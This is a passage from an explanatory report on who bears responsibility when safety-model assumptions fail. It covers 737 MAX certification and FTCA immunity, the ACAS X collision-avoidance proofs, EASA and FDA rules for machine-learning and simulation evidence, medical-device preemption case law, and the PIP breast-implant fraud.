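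Four years later, in *Berkovitz v. United States*, the Court limited the exception. The case concerned a child who had caught polio from a federally licensed vaccine. The Court held that an official has no discretion where a statute or regulation prescribes a specific course of action. The agency could therefore be liable if it had licensed the vaccine without first receiving test data that the law required. *Discretionary Function Exception*, by the law firm Kreindler & Kreindler, summarises the two-part test that courts now apply. The exception protects a decision only if it involves an element of choice and that choice is open to policy analysis. The firm lists spot checks in aircraft certification among the protected activities.

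Relatives of Samya Stumo, who died on the Ethiopian flight, filed a claim with the FAA in 2019 (Rucinski, 2019, *Family of American Killed in 737 Max Crash Sues Boeing, Ethiopian Airlines*). No published judgment against the agency has followed. Some lawyers think that delegation offers a way around *Varig*. The statute permits delegation only to qualified people, and the FAA has discretion to decide whether a Boeing engineer is technically competent. But if the FAA knew that commercial pressure was shaping how Boeing directed those engineers, Nunn (2020) argues in *Grounded*, it may have delegated its powers to people who were not qualified. The Points Guy describes a related argument by the aviation lawyer Mike Danko, who cites a 2005 appeals ruling that the government may choose how to carry out its responsibility but has no discretion "to abdicate its responsibility".

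Both versions face serious objections. The system that the Supreme Court considered in *Varig* already included delegation to manufacturers' employees, and the Court described it without treating it as an abdication. Congress has also repeatedly approved delegation. For the MAX, the FAA could show that it kept many of the certification plans for itself and reviewed the flight controls for years, even if it understood MCAS poorly. Claimants also cannot simply attribute the Boeing engineers' carelessness to the government, because the Act covers the negligence of government employees, and the Special Committee notes that people with delegated powers represent the FAA without being its employees. Nunn's argument therefore depends on proving what FAA officials knew about the pressure at Boeing.

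Section 119(b) may give future claimants a better argument. Before 2020, the FAA could choose how closely to examine an assumption about pilots. Now it cannot issue a certificate unless the applicant has shown that it used realistic response times. If the FAA approved an aircraft without any such showing, the reasoning in *Berkovitz* suggests that the discretionary function exception would not protect the government. But if the FAA accepted a weak showing, the government would argue that deciding what is realistic is still a matter of discretion.

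## Formal proofs and machine learning in aircraft certification

Industry standards already call for aircraft makers to record and check assumptions like the one Boeing made about pilots. The main standard for developing aircraft systems is ARP4754B, which the engineering association SAE International published in December 2023. DO-178C covers software, and its supplement DO-333 covers mathematical proofs about software. Together, these documents set out who must justify which assumption, but they are poorly suited to machine learning.

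### Assumptions about the aircraft and its software

Under ARP4754B, engineers should state each assumption, pass it on to everyone whose work depends on it, and justify it with data. Engineers adopt some assumptions as placeholders early in a project, before they have the facts. To validate a placeholder, they obtain the facts and remove any conflict with them. If a false assumption could seriously reduce safety, ARP4754B suggests showing that the design limits the consequences, as a rain sensor might in the braking example.

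Engineers can validate a requirement by test, analysis or review, or by pointing to similar equipment already in service. Similarity is the weakest of these methods when the doubt is about human behaviour, because an assumption can pass from one aircraft to the next without anyone testing it. For functions whose failure would be hazardous or catastrophic, someone other than the person who made the assumptions should validate them, although both may work for the same company. Functions with less severe ratings do not need this independent check. A mistaken assumption that lowers a function's rating can therefore escape independent validation.

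DO-178C, which the standards body RTCA published in 2011, starts from the requirements that system engineers hand to the software developer. The developer refines them, writes the code and verifies each stage against the one before. Software must meet 71 objectives if its failure could be catastrophic, and 26 if the effects would be minor. The developer must report any contradictions found in the system requirements, and send back any requirements it has added so that safety engineers can assess them. The system engineers still have to judge whether a system requirement, such as MCAS's reliance on one sensor, suits the real world.

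DO-333 lets an applicant replace some reviews and tests with proof. The applicant must show that the notation has a precise mathematical meaning and that the method is sound, meaning it never reports a property as true when it might be false. The applicant must also describe and justify every assumption in the analysis, such as those about the processor or the range of the input data. For example, a proof might show that a program never overflows if its altitude input lies between −2,000 and 60,000 feet. The software team can justify that range from the sensor's specification, but the system engineers must again establish whether the sensor meets that specification when it ices over.

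| Item | Who writes it | Who checks it | Who accepts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions about the aircraft, crew and surroundings (ARP4754B) | The applicant's engineers, with suppliers | The applicant's staff, independent of the author for the most critical functions | The authority, or company employees acting for it |
| Software requirements, code and tests (DO-178C) | The software developer, often a supplier | The developer's verification staff, then the applicant | The authority or its delegates, mainly from a plan and a final summary |
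| Assumptions in a proof about software (DO-333) | The team that carries out the proof | Reviewers at the developer and the applicant | The authority or its delegates, as part of the software evidence |

The authority can inspect the underlying records, but it cannot read all of them. An assumption in a supplier's proof may pass through two companies before a certifier can question it.

### What the ACAS X proof assumes about pilots

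The FAA developed ACAS X to warn airline pilots of an impending collision and tell them to climb, descend or hold their vertical speed. It is meant to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The standard version looks up its advice in a precomputed table and contains no trained model. EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026) lists a March 2025 Commission regulation as part of the work to allow aircraft with the airliner version, ACAS Xa, into European airspace.

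With FAA sponsorship, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) set out to prove when the advice is safe. In their sample advisories, the pilot begins to respond after five seconds and then accelerates up or down at a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity. For each type of advice, they worked out a *safe region*, the set of relative positions and speeds from which a pilot who responds this way will stay clear of the other aircraft. They simplified the encounter to two aircraft approaching each other in a vertical plane. The proof took hundreds of hours of human work, according to *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022).

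*Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) restates the theorem. Writing L for the condition that the encounter is in the safe region, it reads:

(init ∧ L) → [((advisory; ?L ∪ skip); acc; motion)*] nocol

The part before the arrow gives the starting conditions, which are basic facts about the advice and the constants (init) and a position in the safe region. The square brackets mean "after every possible run of", and the star means the steps inside can repeat any number of times. In each round, the system either issues new advice that passes the test L or leaves the old advice in place (skip). The pilot then accelerates in line with the advice, and the aircraft move. The conclusion, nocol, is that the aircraft never collide.

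The theorem covers only advice that passes the test, so Jeannin and colleagues checked whether the advice in the FAA's table passes. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (2016) discusses cases in which the version of the system then under development gave advice that conflicted with their theorem. Not every conflict is dangerous, because the basic theorem requires each piece of advice to remain safe with no further advice, whereas the real system can correct itself a few seconds later. The researchers therefore extended the proof to sequences of advice. The comparison still gave the FAA a list of specific situations to investigate before the system entered service, which a simple pass or fail result would not have done.

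A simplified encounter shows how much depends on the pilot. Two aircraft are flying level at the same height, and in 12 seconds they will be within 500 feet of each other horizontally. The system tells one pilot to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. If the pilot starts after five seconds and accelerates upward at a quarter of *g*, about 8 feet per second squared, the aircraft takes 3.1 seconds to reach that rate and gains 39 feet. It climbs another 97 feet in the remaining 3.9 seconds, which puts it 136 feet above the other aircraft and clear of it.

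| What happens | Vertical separation after 12 seconds |
|---|---|
| Pilot responds as assumed | 136 feet |
| Pilot starts after 8 seconds instead of 5 | 61 feet |
| Pilot starts on time but pulls half as hard | 97 feet |
| Pilot responds as assumed, but the other aircraft climbs at 500 feet per minute | 36 feet |

Only the first case avoids a near mid-air collision. The pilot can be up to about 1.4 seconds late before the separation falls below 100 feet. In the other cases the theorem remains true, but it gives no guarantee because its conditions no longer hold.

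The delay and the acceleration are symbols in the theorem, so their values can be changed without a new proof. Someone who measures slower responses can set the delay to eight seconds and get a smaller safe region. The researchers are therefore accountable for the relationship between delay and safety, while whoever chooses a delay of five seconds is accountable for that figure. For ACAS X, that is largely the FAA, which developed the system and also approves the aircraft that carry it.

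Allowing for a longer delay still does not cover a pilot who does the opposite of what the system advises. Over Überlingen in Germany in 2002, the older system, TCAS, instructed the crew of a Tupolev airliner to climb while an air traffic controller was telling them to descend. They descended and collided with a cargo aircraft whose crew was following its own TCAS advice, and 71 people died. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) relaxes a different assumption by treating the encounter as a game in which the pilot of the other aircraft makes independent decisions. This model is more realistic than the earlier one, but the pilot who receives the advice needs a more extreme manoeuvre to stay safe when the other pilot's decisions are unhelpful.

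### Why a trained model needs different rules

Engineers have proposed replacing the ACAS X table with neural networks because the table is too large for the computers certified for aircraft. The networks use less memory but do not reproduce the table exactly. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2025) describes *Safety Net*, a hybrid design that is meant to save memory while keeping the stored advice correct. This is possible because the table supplies the right answer for every entry.

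Most uses of machine learning have no such table. No engineer can write a requirement that describes every runway as a pattern of pixels, so the developer collects thousands of pictures, labels the runways in them, and uses them in place of the requirement. According to the same paper, this is why existing standards such as DO-178C are insufficient for learned components. Relying on pictures also makes assumptions harder to find. If none of the pictures show snow, the developer has in effect assumed that snow does not matter, but nobody has written that down where a reviewer could challenge it.

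The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing rules to fill this gap. In November 2025 it published NPA 2025-07, a proposed set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. The proposal responds to the requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act and covers systems that assist people or work alongside them. The rulemaking builds on a 2024 EASA concept paper on machine learning, whose central ideas concern the conditions of use, the data and the training process.

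An applicant first describes how people will use the whole system and in what conditions. EASA calls those conditions the *operational domain*, which corresponds to car makers' "operational design domain". EASA uses "operational design domain" only for the learned component, whose developer must specify conditions in finer detail, including the range and distribution of each parameter. For a runway detector, the aircraft maker might specify "daylight landings on paved runways", which the network's developer would have to turn into sun angles, camera heights, surface colours and weather. The rest of this section calls the first set of conditions the aircraft's domain and the second the network's domain.

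The developer then uses the network's domain to check whether the training and test data are complete and representative, and to decide what the component should do when it receives an input unlike any in its data. *Learning assurance* is EASA's term for everything a developer does to find and correct errors in the learning process, to give enough confidence that the component performs as required. All of this relies on the list of conditions, so if snow is missing from the list, a data set without snow will count as complete.

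EASA's framework gives developers only limited guidance on translating the aircraft's operating conditions into the conditions its neural network must handle, according to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026). The aircraft maker usually knows where the aircraft will fly, and the developer knows what can cause a network to make errors. A condition such as snow can be missed because each reasonably believes the other has considered it.

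In a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) lists questions that an authority might ask an applicant. They include what the system should not be used for, whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal conditions, and how the company will detect declining performance or changing data once the system is in service. The question about the human role might have exposed the 737 MAX assumption if someone had insisted on evidence for the answer. EASA also asks who remains responsible for a decision under advanced automation, but does not answer that question in the paper.

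Following EASA's guidance will not necessarily protect an applicant. In its concept paper, EASA disclaims any liability for the accuracy and completeness of the guidance and states that the guidance does not guarantee approval. An applicant who copies an assumption from it would have a weaker excuse than Boeing, which relied on guidance the FAA had issued without such a clear warning.

### What became of the European proposal

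The consultation was originally to last three months (Bailey, *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation*). It eventually closed on 10 March 2026, according to EASA's list of consultations. Six months later, the agency had still not published its responses to the comments (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). EASA's plan schedules a final decision for 2027.

A second proposal is meant to fit the general framework into the rules for particular activities, such as aircraft design, flight operations and air traffic control. EASA planned to publish it in the first quarter of 2026 but had not done so by September. Until it does, the framework contains general duties without details of how they apply to each kind of approved company. The division of responsibility between an aircraft maker and its suppliers depends on those details.

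In June 2026, EASA also published a draft of its next concept paper, on advanced automation, including operations with no person present. The agency accepted comments until 12 August. The draft is a guide to future rules and does not extend NPA 2025-07.

The group that drafted the first proposal included the FAA and companies with an interest in the result, among them Boeing, Thales and Amazon, according to Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework*. These companies know the technology but may be reluctant to question assumptions they all share. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, considers "black box" systems, whose workings nobody can understand or trace, unsuitable, according to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. EASA is less strict and asks for a level of explanation that fits the situation. The association's test would exclude many neural networks,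 including some that perform well, but an explanation of how a network reached its answer would not by itself show that its training data lacked snow.

The FAA has been slower to write specific rules. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) sets out principles for working within the existing system and introducing AI step by step, starting with lower-risk uses. It distinguishes components that finish learning before approval from those that keep learning in service. Where existing rules do not cover an unusual feature, the FAA can impose special conditions on a particular aircraft. An American applicant would therefore negotiate a learned component's limits case by case, whereas EASA's approach would always require applicants to state them. Case-by-case negotiation can suit a new technology, but it gives later applicants less guidance. EASA intends to harmonise its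 rules with those of other authorities, so the difference may narrow.

### A runway detector trained without snow

Visual landing guidance is one of the worked examples in EASA's concept paper, which drew on a project with the company Daedalean. The following accident is hypothetical.

A data supplier sells 100,000 labelled pictures of runways, none of them with snow. A developer trains a network on 90,000 of them and tests it on the other 10,000. The network finds the runway in 99.9% of the test pictures. An aircraft maker installs it in a system that guides pilots towards the runway, and EASA approves the system for daylight landings with at least five kilometres of visibility. One clear January day in northern Norway, the network marks a ploughed taxiway as the runway. The crew follows the guidance and notices the error too late.

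The 99.9% was a correct result, but it came from pictures without snow. Adding a few snowy pictures might not have revealed the problem, because if they made up 1% of the test set and the network failed on every one, it would still have scored about 99% overall. The developer would have needed a separate test for snow. To show with 95% confidence that the network misses fewer than one snowy runway in 1,000, the developer would need about 3,000 independent pictures with no misses. Hundreds of frames from one approach would not count as independent.

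The data supplier is responsible if the developer ordered pictures from all seasons and the supplier delivered summer pictures under a false description. If the order did not mention seasons, the supplier delivered what it had promised, and it did not know which aircraft would use the network or where they would fly. A supplier should still describe what a collection leaves out, because doing so takes little effort and the buyer may struggle to work out what is missing from 100,000 pictures.

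The developer bears more responsibility. EASA's approach requires it to specify the network's domain and check the data against that domain. Anyone who knows that cameras depend on contrast would think of snow, and the approved conditions, daylight and good visibility, do not exclude it. If the aircraft maker asked for a network that worked in those conditions, the developer should have either collected snowy pictures or excluded snow in writing. If the developer did exclude snow and told the aircraft maker, it properly left the aircraft maker to deal with the problem.

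In most versions of this case, the aircraft maker should answer first to the authority and to the people harmed. It chose the aircraft's domain, knew it was selling to airlines in cold countries, and certified compliance for the whole aircraft. It could also have limited the consequences of a mistake, for example by comparing the camera's output with satellite positioning and a map of the airport. It may later recover money from the developer under their contract. If it could blame the developer from the start, passengers would have to work out who was responsible from a chain of contracts they have never seen. The airline becomes the main suspect only if the flight manual prohibited landings on snowy runways.

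The answer changes if the aircraft had already flown for a winter. European rules require the holder of an aircraft's design approval to collect and analyse reports of failures. Suppose crews had reported several false runway markings in December, or the system had recorded unusually low confidence over snow. The aircraft maker would then have had specific evidence against its assumption, and failing to act on it would be much easier to call careless than the original omission.

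EASA's share of the responsibility depends on what it approved. If the application excluded snow and EASA approved the system with that limit, it did its job. If the application did not mention snow, EASA should have asked, because under its own framework, authorities are supposed to find out a system's limits. Under its founding regulation, EASA must compensate for damage that it or its staff cause in performing their duties. But EU courts generally require a sufficiently serious breach of a rule that protects individuals, and failing to ask one more question about operating conditions might not qualify. The aircraft maker would probably pay for the crash even if EASA's reviewers had approved the incomplete list of conditions.

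## Medical devices: simulated evidence, barred lawsuits and the breast-implant certifier

Aviation authorities are still working out how to judge the assumptions behind a trained model. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, already has a written method for judging computer simulations, which are one kind of safety model. Manufacturers must justify their assumptions under this method. Even if an assumption is wrong, American law often prevents patients from suing over a device that passed the FDA's fullest review. In Europe, where private companies certify devices, patients have sued a certifier.

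### How the FDA judges a simulation

Manufacturers use simulations when testing a device would be unsafe or too expensive. For example, a pacemaker can heat up inside a magnetic resonance scanner and burn the tissue around it, and it would be unethical to expose patients to that danger just to measure the heating. *Credibility assessment of in silico clinical trials for medical devices* (Pathmanathan, Aycock and colleagues, 2024) describes how engineers instead calculate the heating in digital bodies, each with more than 300 tissues. One widely used set contains 15 bodies, built from data on 12 people. The calculated heating could be correct for all 15 bodies but too low for a patient with a very different body.

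The FDA issued its guidance on simulated evidence in November 2023. According to the abstract of the FDA's *Assessing the credibility of computational modeling and simulation in medical device submissions* (2023), applications often lacked a clear reason to trust the simulations in them. The guidance builds on V&V 40, a standard the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published in 2018. The guidance covers simulations that start from physical or biological laws and excludes machine learning. It is only advice, so a manufacturer may justify a simulation another way.

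A manufacturer begins with the *question of interest*, the specific real-world question that the simulation will help answer. The FDA's example, in its January 2024 webinar on the guidance, was whether an implant resists fatigue fracture under the worst load engineers expect. "Is the device safe?" would be too broad. The manufacturer then states the *context of use*, meaning what the simulation will contribute to the answer and what other evidence there will be, such as laboratory or animal tests.

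The next step is to rate the *model risk*, the possibility that the simulation leads to a wrong decision that harms someone. This rating combines the simulation's influence on the decision with the consequence of getting the decision wrong. A simplified version of the grid looks like this:

| | A wrong decision would inconvenience patients | A wrong decision could kill patients |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation supplements other tests | Low risk | Medium risk |
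| Simulation is the only evidence | Medium risk | High risk |

The quality of the simulation does not affect the rating. An FDA scientist stressed in the webinar that the consequence depends only on the question, so a company cannot lower it by arguing that its simulation is good. The rating sets how much evidence the company needs to show that the simulation is good enough.

Verifying a simulation means checking only whether the program solves its equations correctly and how large the numerical errors are. Validating it requires real-world data, as Viceconti, Pappalardo and colleagues (2021) stress in *In silico trials*. They add that a more complex simulation is not always more credible, because each extra parameter can add uncertainty.

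A model can pass validation tests run under the wrong conditions. V&V 40 therefore includes *applicability*, which is how closely the validation tests resemble the intended use. Viceconti and colleagues give the example of a simulated hip implant. Engineers can check the simulation against laboratory strain measurements on a synthetic bone, but the implant will go into patients who move differently and whose bones vary in shape and strength. Close agreement in the laboratory shows little about a patient with brittle bones unless someone can explain why the result should apply to that patient.

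The manufacturer has to supply that explanation. It writes one justification when it plans the tests, saying why the planned evidence will be enough, and another when it has the results. The FDA recommends that the company submit its plan for comment between these two steps. FDA staff acknowledged in the webinar that there is no formula for credibility and that the judgement is partly subjective. But the procedure creates a record of which assumptions the company disclosed and what the FDA said about them, and investigators of the 737 MAX had no comparable record for MCAS.

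One participant asked whether a company could win approval for a device in the highest risk class using simulations alone. An FDA reviewer answered that it was possible in theory but would be hard, because influence and consequence would both be at or near their maximum.

### The simulator that replaced animal trials

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. An automated insulin pump reads a glucose sensor and calculates how much insulin to deliver. Too much insulin can cause seizures, unconsciousness or death, so developers once tested their dosing algorithms on animals before trying them on people. In 2008 the FDA accepted a computer simulator from the universities of Virginia and Padova in place of those animal trials. *In Silico Preclinical Trials*, by Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues, presented the simulator as a proof of concept.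 According to the review *Automated closed-loop control of diabetes*, nobody has since used animal experiments to design such algorithms.

The simulator contains no machine learning. Its 2008 version has 13 differential equations that track how glucose passes from the stomach into the blood, how the liver produces it, how the body uses it, and how insulin spreads from under the skin. A set of 26 parameters adapts these equations to each virtual patient. The 300 virtual patients comprise 100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children. The dosing algorithm receives readings from a simulated sensor and controls a simulated pump. The review *Diabetes Technology* reports that one day of treatment takes less than two seconds to simulate per patient, so a day for all 300 takes about ten minutes.

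The virtual patients were adapted from data on adults without diabetes. Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues (2014) explain in *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator* that when they first released the simulator, reliable data on how the parameters vary together existed only for those adults. The developers kept that pattern of variation and shifted some of the averages, for instance by assuming that the liver of a person with diabetes produces more glucose. They then adjusted the averages again to create adolescents and children. These choices were reasonable given the data, but the virtual children depended on two successive sets of assumptions about how they differed from the adults who had been measured.

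The 2008 version was also weak at low glucose levels, where an insulin pump is most dangerous. Its equation for the glucose that the body takes up under the influence of insulin was:

uptake = (V₀ + Vₓ × X) × G / (K + G)

Here G is the glucose in the tissues, X is the action of insulin, and V₀, Vₓ and K are constants for each patient. As G falls, so does uptake, which slows the fall. Experiments had shown that in real patients, insulin becomes more effective once glucose drops below a certain level. The developers therefore changed the equation in 2013:

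uptake = (V₀ + Vₓ × X × (1 + r × risk)) × G / (K + G)

The new term, risk, is zero while blood glucose is at or above the patient's usual level. It grows as glucose falls below that level and stops growing at 60 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dl). The constant r sets the strength of the effect. The developers tested a simplified form of the equation on data from 32 people with diabetes. Researchers had lowered these people's glucose to 50 mg/dl under controlled conditions.

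The 2013 version also introduced glucagon, a hormone that makes the liver release glucose when the level is low. Omitting glucagon from the 2008 simulator had made low glucose look more dangerous than it was, while omitting the stronger action of insulin had made it look less dangerous. These errors would not have cancelled out for everyone, because the glucagon response tends to fade over years of diabetes, although studies disagree about how fast. The 2008 simulator was therefore probably too optimistic for people who had had diabetes for decades.

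According to the review *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes*, the 2013 revision also kept the assumption that a virtual patient would have the same glucose curve after eating the same meal at breakfast, lunch or dinner. In real patients, the response to insulin changes during the day.

A rough calculation shows why this could matter. An adult with the simulator's average weight and insulin needs uses about 42.5 units a day. Under a clinical rule of thumb, dividing 1,700 by that amount estimates how far one unit lowers glucose, in this case 40 mg/dl. Suppose this person needs one unit for every 10 grams of carbohydrate at breakfast but one for every 15 grams at dinner. A dinner with 60 grams requires four units, but an algorithm tuned on breakfast would give six. The two extra units would lower glucose by about 80 mg/dl, from a normal 120 to a dangerous 40.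 A pump that detects the fall can stop delivering insulin but cannot remove the insulin already injected.

Dalla Man and colleagues wrote that the FDA had accepted both versions for a single meal only, and that users could simulate several meals but the results would not be realistic. In *UVA/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator Goes From Single Meal to Single Day* (2018), Visentin, Schiavon and colleagues added variation over the day and the rise in glucose at night. This extended the simulator's valid range to one day, ten years after the FDA first accepted it. An illness that changes a patient's insulin needs for a week is still outside that range.

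Some users of the older versions repeated the warning. *Towards the Integration of an Islet-Based Biosensor in Closed-Loop Therapies* lists as "Assumption 1" that the response to insulin does not vary with the time of day, and acknowledges that this limits what its simulations of several meals can show. This includes everything an assumption register entry needs except the name of a responsible person.

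Simulating more patients would not have corrected any of these errors. If an algorithm harms none of 300 virtual patients, one can be 95% confident that it would harm fewer than about 1% of the population they were drawn from. With 30,000 patients, which take a night to simulate, the figure drops to 0.01%. But both figures describe the virtual population, whose members all have the same equations. The 2013 version also rejected virtual patients whose combination of parameters was too far from the average, with a cutoff at the 95th percentile. This removed some physiologically impossible patients and possibly some who were merely unusual.

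The context of use limited the damage such errors could do. The simulator replaced animal trials, but algorithms still had to be tested afterwards in people under medical supervision. The review *Diabetes Technology* warns that good results in simulation do not guarantee the same in patients, and recommends simulation mainly for testing extreme situations and ruling out bad designs. A company that used the same simulator to avoid a human trial would be giving it far more influence, and would need much stronger evidence for the same equations.

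Responsibility for a wrong result would depend on who had exceeded the stated limits. A company that tested a full day of dosing on the 2013 version and offered the result as proof of safety could not blame the universities, because they had published the single-meal limit. If the company had simulated only a single meal and the equations were still wrong, the FDA's acceptance of the tool would be a good defence against a charge of carelessness. At least 32 academic groups, as well as companies, had used the 2008 version by 2014, so a flaw in it could have reached many products at once, and no group or company would have had much reason to look for it alone.

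### FDA rules for devices with trained models

The simulation guidance does not cover trained models. For a device that combines physical equations with machine learning, FDA staff advise the manufacturer to assess the parts separately as far as possible. Two other documents cover AI, and only one is final.

The FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), covers changes to a device after approval. A manufacturer that wants to retrain a network on more data would normally need the FDA's permission for any change that could significantly affect safety. It can instead submit a plan with its original application, describing the intended changes, the method for retraining and testing, and the expected benefits and risks. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that once the FDA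 has authorised the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application for each one. A change outside the plan can still require a new application.

In its retraining method, the company should explain how it will collect new data, keep training and test data separate, and check that both represent the device's intended patients. It should also state the performance level an update must reach and how it will tell users about the change. An earlier final version added a section on how companies can revise the plan itself once they have experience with it, according to RAPS (2024), a professional association for regulatory specialists.

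In January 2025 the FDA proposed broader guidance on the whole life of an AI-enabled device, including its design, development, deployment and maintenance (as summarised by Morrison Foerster, 2025). Chen (2026), in *FDA AI-Enabled Device Software Guidance*, still described it as a draft in May 2026, and an undated FDA agenda puts the final version on its "B-list", the lower of two priority levels. The draft recommends that manufacturers describe where their training and test data came from, compare the people in the data with the intended patients, and report performance separately for relevant groups. It also encourages them to monitor performance after sale, because patients, scanners and clinical practice can change.

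These recommendations would make it harder to overlook a gap like the missing snow in the runway example, but a pre-authorised plan can also repeat a modelling error. Suppose a company sells software that detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays of patients of any age. Under its plan, an updated network must find at least 95% of the collapsed lungs in a fixed set of test images that all happen to come from adults. Each update could pass while the network got steadily worse at reading X-rays of children. The FDA would have reviewed the test once, before any of the updates existed. After that, the problem would probably come to light only if the company's monitoring tracked results for children separately.

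The FDA seems to want a common approach. According to RAPS, its draft on AI models in applications for new drugs proposes the same starting points as for device simulations: the question of interest, the context of use, and model risk, which combines influence with consequence.

### When FDA approval blocks a lawsuit

Approval of a medical device can prevent patients injured by it from getting compensation. The Medical Device Amendments of 1976 bar states from imposing safety requirements on a device that are "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. American product liability is mostly state law, so the courts had to decide whether a jury's verdict counts as a state requirement. Where it does, federal law overrides the claim, which lawyers call *preemption*. The two leading cases concerned a pacemaker and a catheter, and neither involved machine learning.

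The answer depends on how the device reached the market. Devices in the highest risk class generally need *premarket approval*, in which the FDA examines evidence of safety and effectiveness and approves a specific design. Most others that need review go through *510(k) clearance*, in which the manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. According to the Supreme Court, the average review takes 1,200 hours for premarket approval and 20 hours for clearance. In 2005 the FDA cleared 3,148 devices and gave premarket approval to 32.

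Lora Lohr needed emergency surgery after her pacemaker failed, allegedly because of a defective wire. The FDA had cleared the pacemaker as equivalent to older ones. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court allowed her claims to go ahead. It reasoned that a review for equivalence does not establish that a design is safe, and so imposes no federal design requirement that a verdict could conflict with.

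The U.S. Supreme Court reached the opposite result in *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc* (2008). A balloon catheter had burst in Charles Riegel's artery during heart treatment. The label advised against using the catheter in an artery like his, and his doctor had inflated it beyond the pressure on the label. This catheter had premarket approval, and the Court held by eight votes to one that the approval barred the Riegels' claims. The Congressional Research Service's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc* lists the kinds of claim that the ruling blocks when they go beyond federal requirements, including strict liability, breach of implied warranty, and negligence in design, testing or labelling.

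Automated insulin pumps have reached the market by both routes. The FDA gave Medtronic's MiniMed 670G premarket approval in 2016 and cleared Insulet's Omnipod 5 in 2022. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that two pumps had the same false assumption about insulin at dinner time, and that each injured a patient. The patients' chances would differ greatly:

| Situation | The patient's claim against the manufacturer |
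|---|---|
| Premarket approval, and the company followed it | Usually barred, so the patient or a health insurer bears the cost |
| Premarket approval, but the company departed from it | Can proceed if state law imposes the same duty as federal law |
| Clearance as equivalent to an older device | Usually not barred, but the patient must still prove the case |
| The company deceived the FDA | Barred if the claim rests only on the deception of the FDA |

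The last row comes from *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001), in which the Supreme Court held that policing fraud against the FDA is the federal government's job. Suing the FDA instead is difficult, because its decisions about how closely to examine an application can have the same discretionary-function protection as the FAA's.

The second row matters most for errors that are discovered after approval. Federal rules require manufacturers to report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA. If a pump maker received reports of low glucose after dinner and did not pass them on, a patient could argue that it had broken a federal duty that state law also recognises. In *Stengel v. Medtronic* (2013), a federal appeals court allowed such a claim over a pain-medicine pump. Other appeals courts have rejected similar claims, so the result can depend on where the patient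 lives.

A pre-authorised plan for changes to an AI device would probably fit the same pattern, although there is little case law on it. If the device had premarket approval and the company followed the plan, the company could argue that the FDA had approved the updates in advance. If the company skipped a test that the plan required, it would have departed from its approval, and the patient would have a better case.

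### Whether approval should protect the manufacturer

Justice Antonin Scalia based the majority opinion in *Riegel* mainly on the wording of the statute, but he also defended the result. He argued that the FDA weighs a device's risks and benefits for all patients, while a jury sees the injured person and not the patients the device helped. He mentioned a heart pump for children that the FDA had approved even though fewer than half of the children who received it survived. A jury that heard only about one child's death might have called the pump unreasonably dangerous, although the children who survived might have had no better option. The Department of Justice also argued for preemption in a brief supporting Medtronic. Manufacturers add that they cannot design one product to satisfy juries in fifty states.

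Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the only dissenter, found it unlikely that a law meant to protect patients had taken away their right to compensation without anyone in Congress saying so. Congress had passed the 1976 law after the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device, injured thousands of women, many of whom were suing its maker. She noted that the FDA had once regarded lawsuits as a separate layer of protection. Under her reading, a manufacturer could still have told the jury that it had complied with FDA rules, which would often have been persuasive.

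Scalia's argument is much stronger for known risks than for modelling errors. The FDA knew that many of the children with the heart pump would die, and approved it anyway. But the agency cannot weigh a risk that is missing from the safety model. If nobody told the reviewers that a simulator treated breakfast and dinner alike, their approval did not mean they had judged the danger at dinner worth accepting. The statute does not distinguish between the two cases, and *Riegel* protects the manufacturer in both.

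One possible reform is to bar claims only over risks that the manufacturer had disclosed to the FDA. Companies would then have a reason to list their assumptions, and the justification in a credibility report would show what they had disclosed. But lawyers for injured patients would look for some undisclosed detail in every case, and companies might respond with lists too long for anyone to read. Courts could limit both problems by asking whether the reviewers had enough information to recognise the risk. Congress would have to make the change, and a 2009 bill to reverse *Riegel* did not pass.

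Under *Lohr*, a patient can sue but must still show that the design was defective or the company careless, so the manufacturer is not liable for every modelling error. The court again faces the difficulty of judging an assumption in hindsight. The difference between the routes rewards thorough review, because a company that submits its assumptions to 1,200 hours of scrutiny gains protection from lawsuits. But it also makes a patient with a high-risk implant less likely to be compensated than a patient with a simpler product, even though an error in the implant is likely to do more harm.

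### The certifier of the PIP breast implants

In the European Union, a manufacturer of a high-risk device hires a *notified body*, a private organisation that a national authority has designated to certify products. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) hired Germany's TÜV Rheinland to certify its breast implants. The approved design used medical-grade silicone gel, but for years PIP secretly filled most of its implants with a cheaper, unapproved industrial gel. French inspectors discovered the substitution in March 2010. By then, roughly 300,000 or more women around the world had received PIP implants, which were more likely to rupture than other brands.

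This was fraud, and in 2013 a French court sentenced PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison. PIP had already gone into liquidation, and its insurance covered only implants fitted in France. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2020 that EU law did not prohibit that restriction. Women who received implants outside France had little prospect of compensation from PIP or its insurer, so many sought it from TÜV Rheinland.

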